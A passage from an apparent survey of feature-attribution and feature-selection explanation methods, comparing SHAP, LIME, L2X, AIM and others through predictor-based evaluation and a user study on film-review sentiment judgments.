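SHAP ranks first in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which turns each explanation into a predictor and measures how much of the original model it captures. SHAP scored 0.258 higher than LIME, and 0.085 and 0.096 higher than two methods that plot the effect of one feature at a time. LIME's score changed by more than 0.2 between two ways of building the predictor, while SHAP's changed by only 0.025. A set of selected features has no contributions to add up, so it couldn't be included in this comparison without further training.

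Some researchers avoid the comparison for this reason. In *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation*, Massi (2026) tests a new importance score against INVASE but leaves out SHAP, arguing that SHAP values are not directly comparable with the new score. That is true of the numbers, but rankings can still be compared, as Ellinson and colleagues did.

### Studies with people

User studies of selectors have not settled the question either. Chen and colleagues tested only L2X with people. Jethani and colleagues had radiologists rank explanations from four selectors but did not include SHAP scores. Vo and colleagues asked 30 students to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative from ten words chosen by AIM, L2X or LIME.

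| Method | Correct, excluding neutral answers | Neutral or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.1% | 8.4% |
| L2X | 83.0% | 12.2% |
| LIME | 84.1% | 19.2% |

LIME appears slightly better than L2X, but students were undecided far more often with LIME's words. If we count undecided answers as failures, L2X scores about 73%, LIME about 68%, and AIM about 83%.

These studies measure whether people can guess a classifier's decision from the words, which is easiest when the classifier relies on words that people would also use, such as "worst" and "boring". If a classifier had learned that films with a certain actor get bad reviews, the actor's name would be the right word to show, but most of the students would have marked it as neutral.
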